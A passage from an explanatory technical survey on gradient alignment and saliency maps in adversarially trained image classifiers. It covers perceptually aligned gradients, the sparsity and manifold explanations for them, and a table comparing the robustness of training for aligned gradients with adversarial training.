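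Alignment also depends on which input is encoded as zero. In the earlier example, subtracting 18 from x₁ raises the alignment from 0.41 to 5.36 without changing the gradient.

Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On MNIST, black pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the dot product. If a map marks the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, the entries there are informative, but they reduce the alignment because they increase the gradient's norm.

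Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, compared saliency maps for bird photographs with records of where experts looked. The ordinary network's maps highlighted the whole bird, whereas the experts concentrated on particular parts, such as the head. Norm-regularized adversarial training raised the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps and those in the experts' gaze maps from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

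People prefer the saliency maps of robust networks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a classifier's decision. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones, though participants often called the adversarially trained networks' maps "sharper but incomplete."

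However, the maps were not clearly more faithful. In a deletion test on three datasets, adversarial training changed the plain gradient's scores from 0.22, 0.20 and 0.13 to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.13. It also made the maps less stable relative to the output, so they could change noticeably when the logits barely changed.

### Other explanations

Much of the later literature studies "perceptually aligned gradients." In the usual sense, a network has them if changing an image along the gradient of a class score adds features that people associate with that class. This requires the gradient to resemble a change toward the class rather than the input itself.

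This effect doesn't require adversarial training or high robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found it in networks that were trained against very small perturbations and were not highly robust.

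One explanation is that the kind of attack used in training affects the saliency map. If an attack can change every pixel by at most ε, it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on that sum, which tends to set many entries to zero. Gong and colleagues derive this and similar rules for other limits on the attack.

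In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the width and the amount of data grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, a close variant of adversarial training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes a weighted sum of the average absolute gradient entries and a measure of complexity. The result allows hidden biases, so it does not depend on homogeneity.

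This explains why background noise disappears, but not why the remaining pixels trace the object. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation did not increase one standard measure of sparsity. Etmann and colleagues penalized the Euclidean length of the gradient, so sparsity is probably not why objects were visible in their maps.

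Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a broader explanation. Natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel combinations. At each image, the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that, for small random noise, a classifier is relatively insensitive to changes that leave the surface exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface.

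A penalty on the gradient's length applies equally to both parts, but the network needs only the part along the surface to distinguish real images. It can therefore shrink the perpendicular part without losing accuracy on those images. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about its class. They don't prove that robust training leads to such gradients, but they tested whether it does with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. As the penalty grew, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that moved an image off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same.

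This fits the argument from homogeneity. A slightly dimmed photograph is still a plausible photograph, so the direction of x lies roughly along the surface. Removing the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface shortens the gradient without changing its dot product with x, so the alignment rises. Unlike Euler's identity, this reasoning also applies to networks with biases.

The main disagreement is about very robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which stood in for the ideal classifier. The similarity peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, and accuracy fell steeply as the networks became insensitive to changes along the surface too. In a homogeneous network, the alignment of the margin's gradient would keep rising with the linearized distance. Both can be true because alignment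 compares the gradient with the input rather than with a diffusion model's gradient.

More recent results also depend on what is measured. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients attackers use to reconstruct training data generally had more recognizable structure in more robust networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs a network assigns to a class. The match improved slightly with robustness but stayed close to chance.

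### Does training for aligned gradients produce robustness?

Training a network to have aligned gradients can make it much more robust, even if it never sees a perturbed image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a loss that rewards a small angle between each logit's gradient and a target direction. The simplest targets point from the image to a representative of the class, such as the average of its training images. The best came from a diffusion model, by subtracting its gradient for images in general from its gradient for images of that class. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had these accuracies, in percent:

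| Training | Clean images | Attack of Euclidean length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients toward class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Training with class-average targets pushes the margin's gradient to point from one class to another, not to resemble the input. If the gradients of two logits equal r₁ − x and r₂ − x, where r₁ and r₂ are the class averages, then x cancels and the margin's gradient is r₁ − r₂. The training therefore doesn't simply reverse Etmann and colleagues' argument, in which a margin gradient better aligned with the input means a larger linearized distance in a homogeneous network.

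Etmann and colleagues had suggested a penalty that does reward resemblance to the input:

‖x‖²‖∇f(x)‖² − ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩².

The penalty is zero when the gradient is parallel to the input. They warned that it also penalizes long gradients, so any gain in robustness might not come from the alignment. Ganz and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the gradient's direction.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet with an image transformer. They trained it to concentrate its class gradients on the edges in each image, without penalizing the gradients' length. Accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, rose from 0% to 35%, compared with 56% for adversarial training. Applying the same idea to the loss gradient or to the saliency map did not work well.

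*Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that a training method designed to improve saliency maps made networks more resistant to attacks, contrary to earlier findings.

Resemblance still doesn't determine how robust a network is. The edge-trained transformer was much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, even though its saliency maps followed the edges slightly more closely, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.56.
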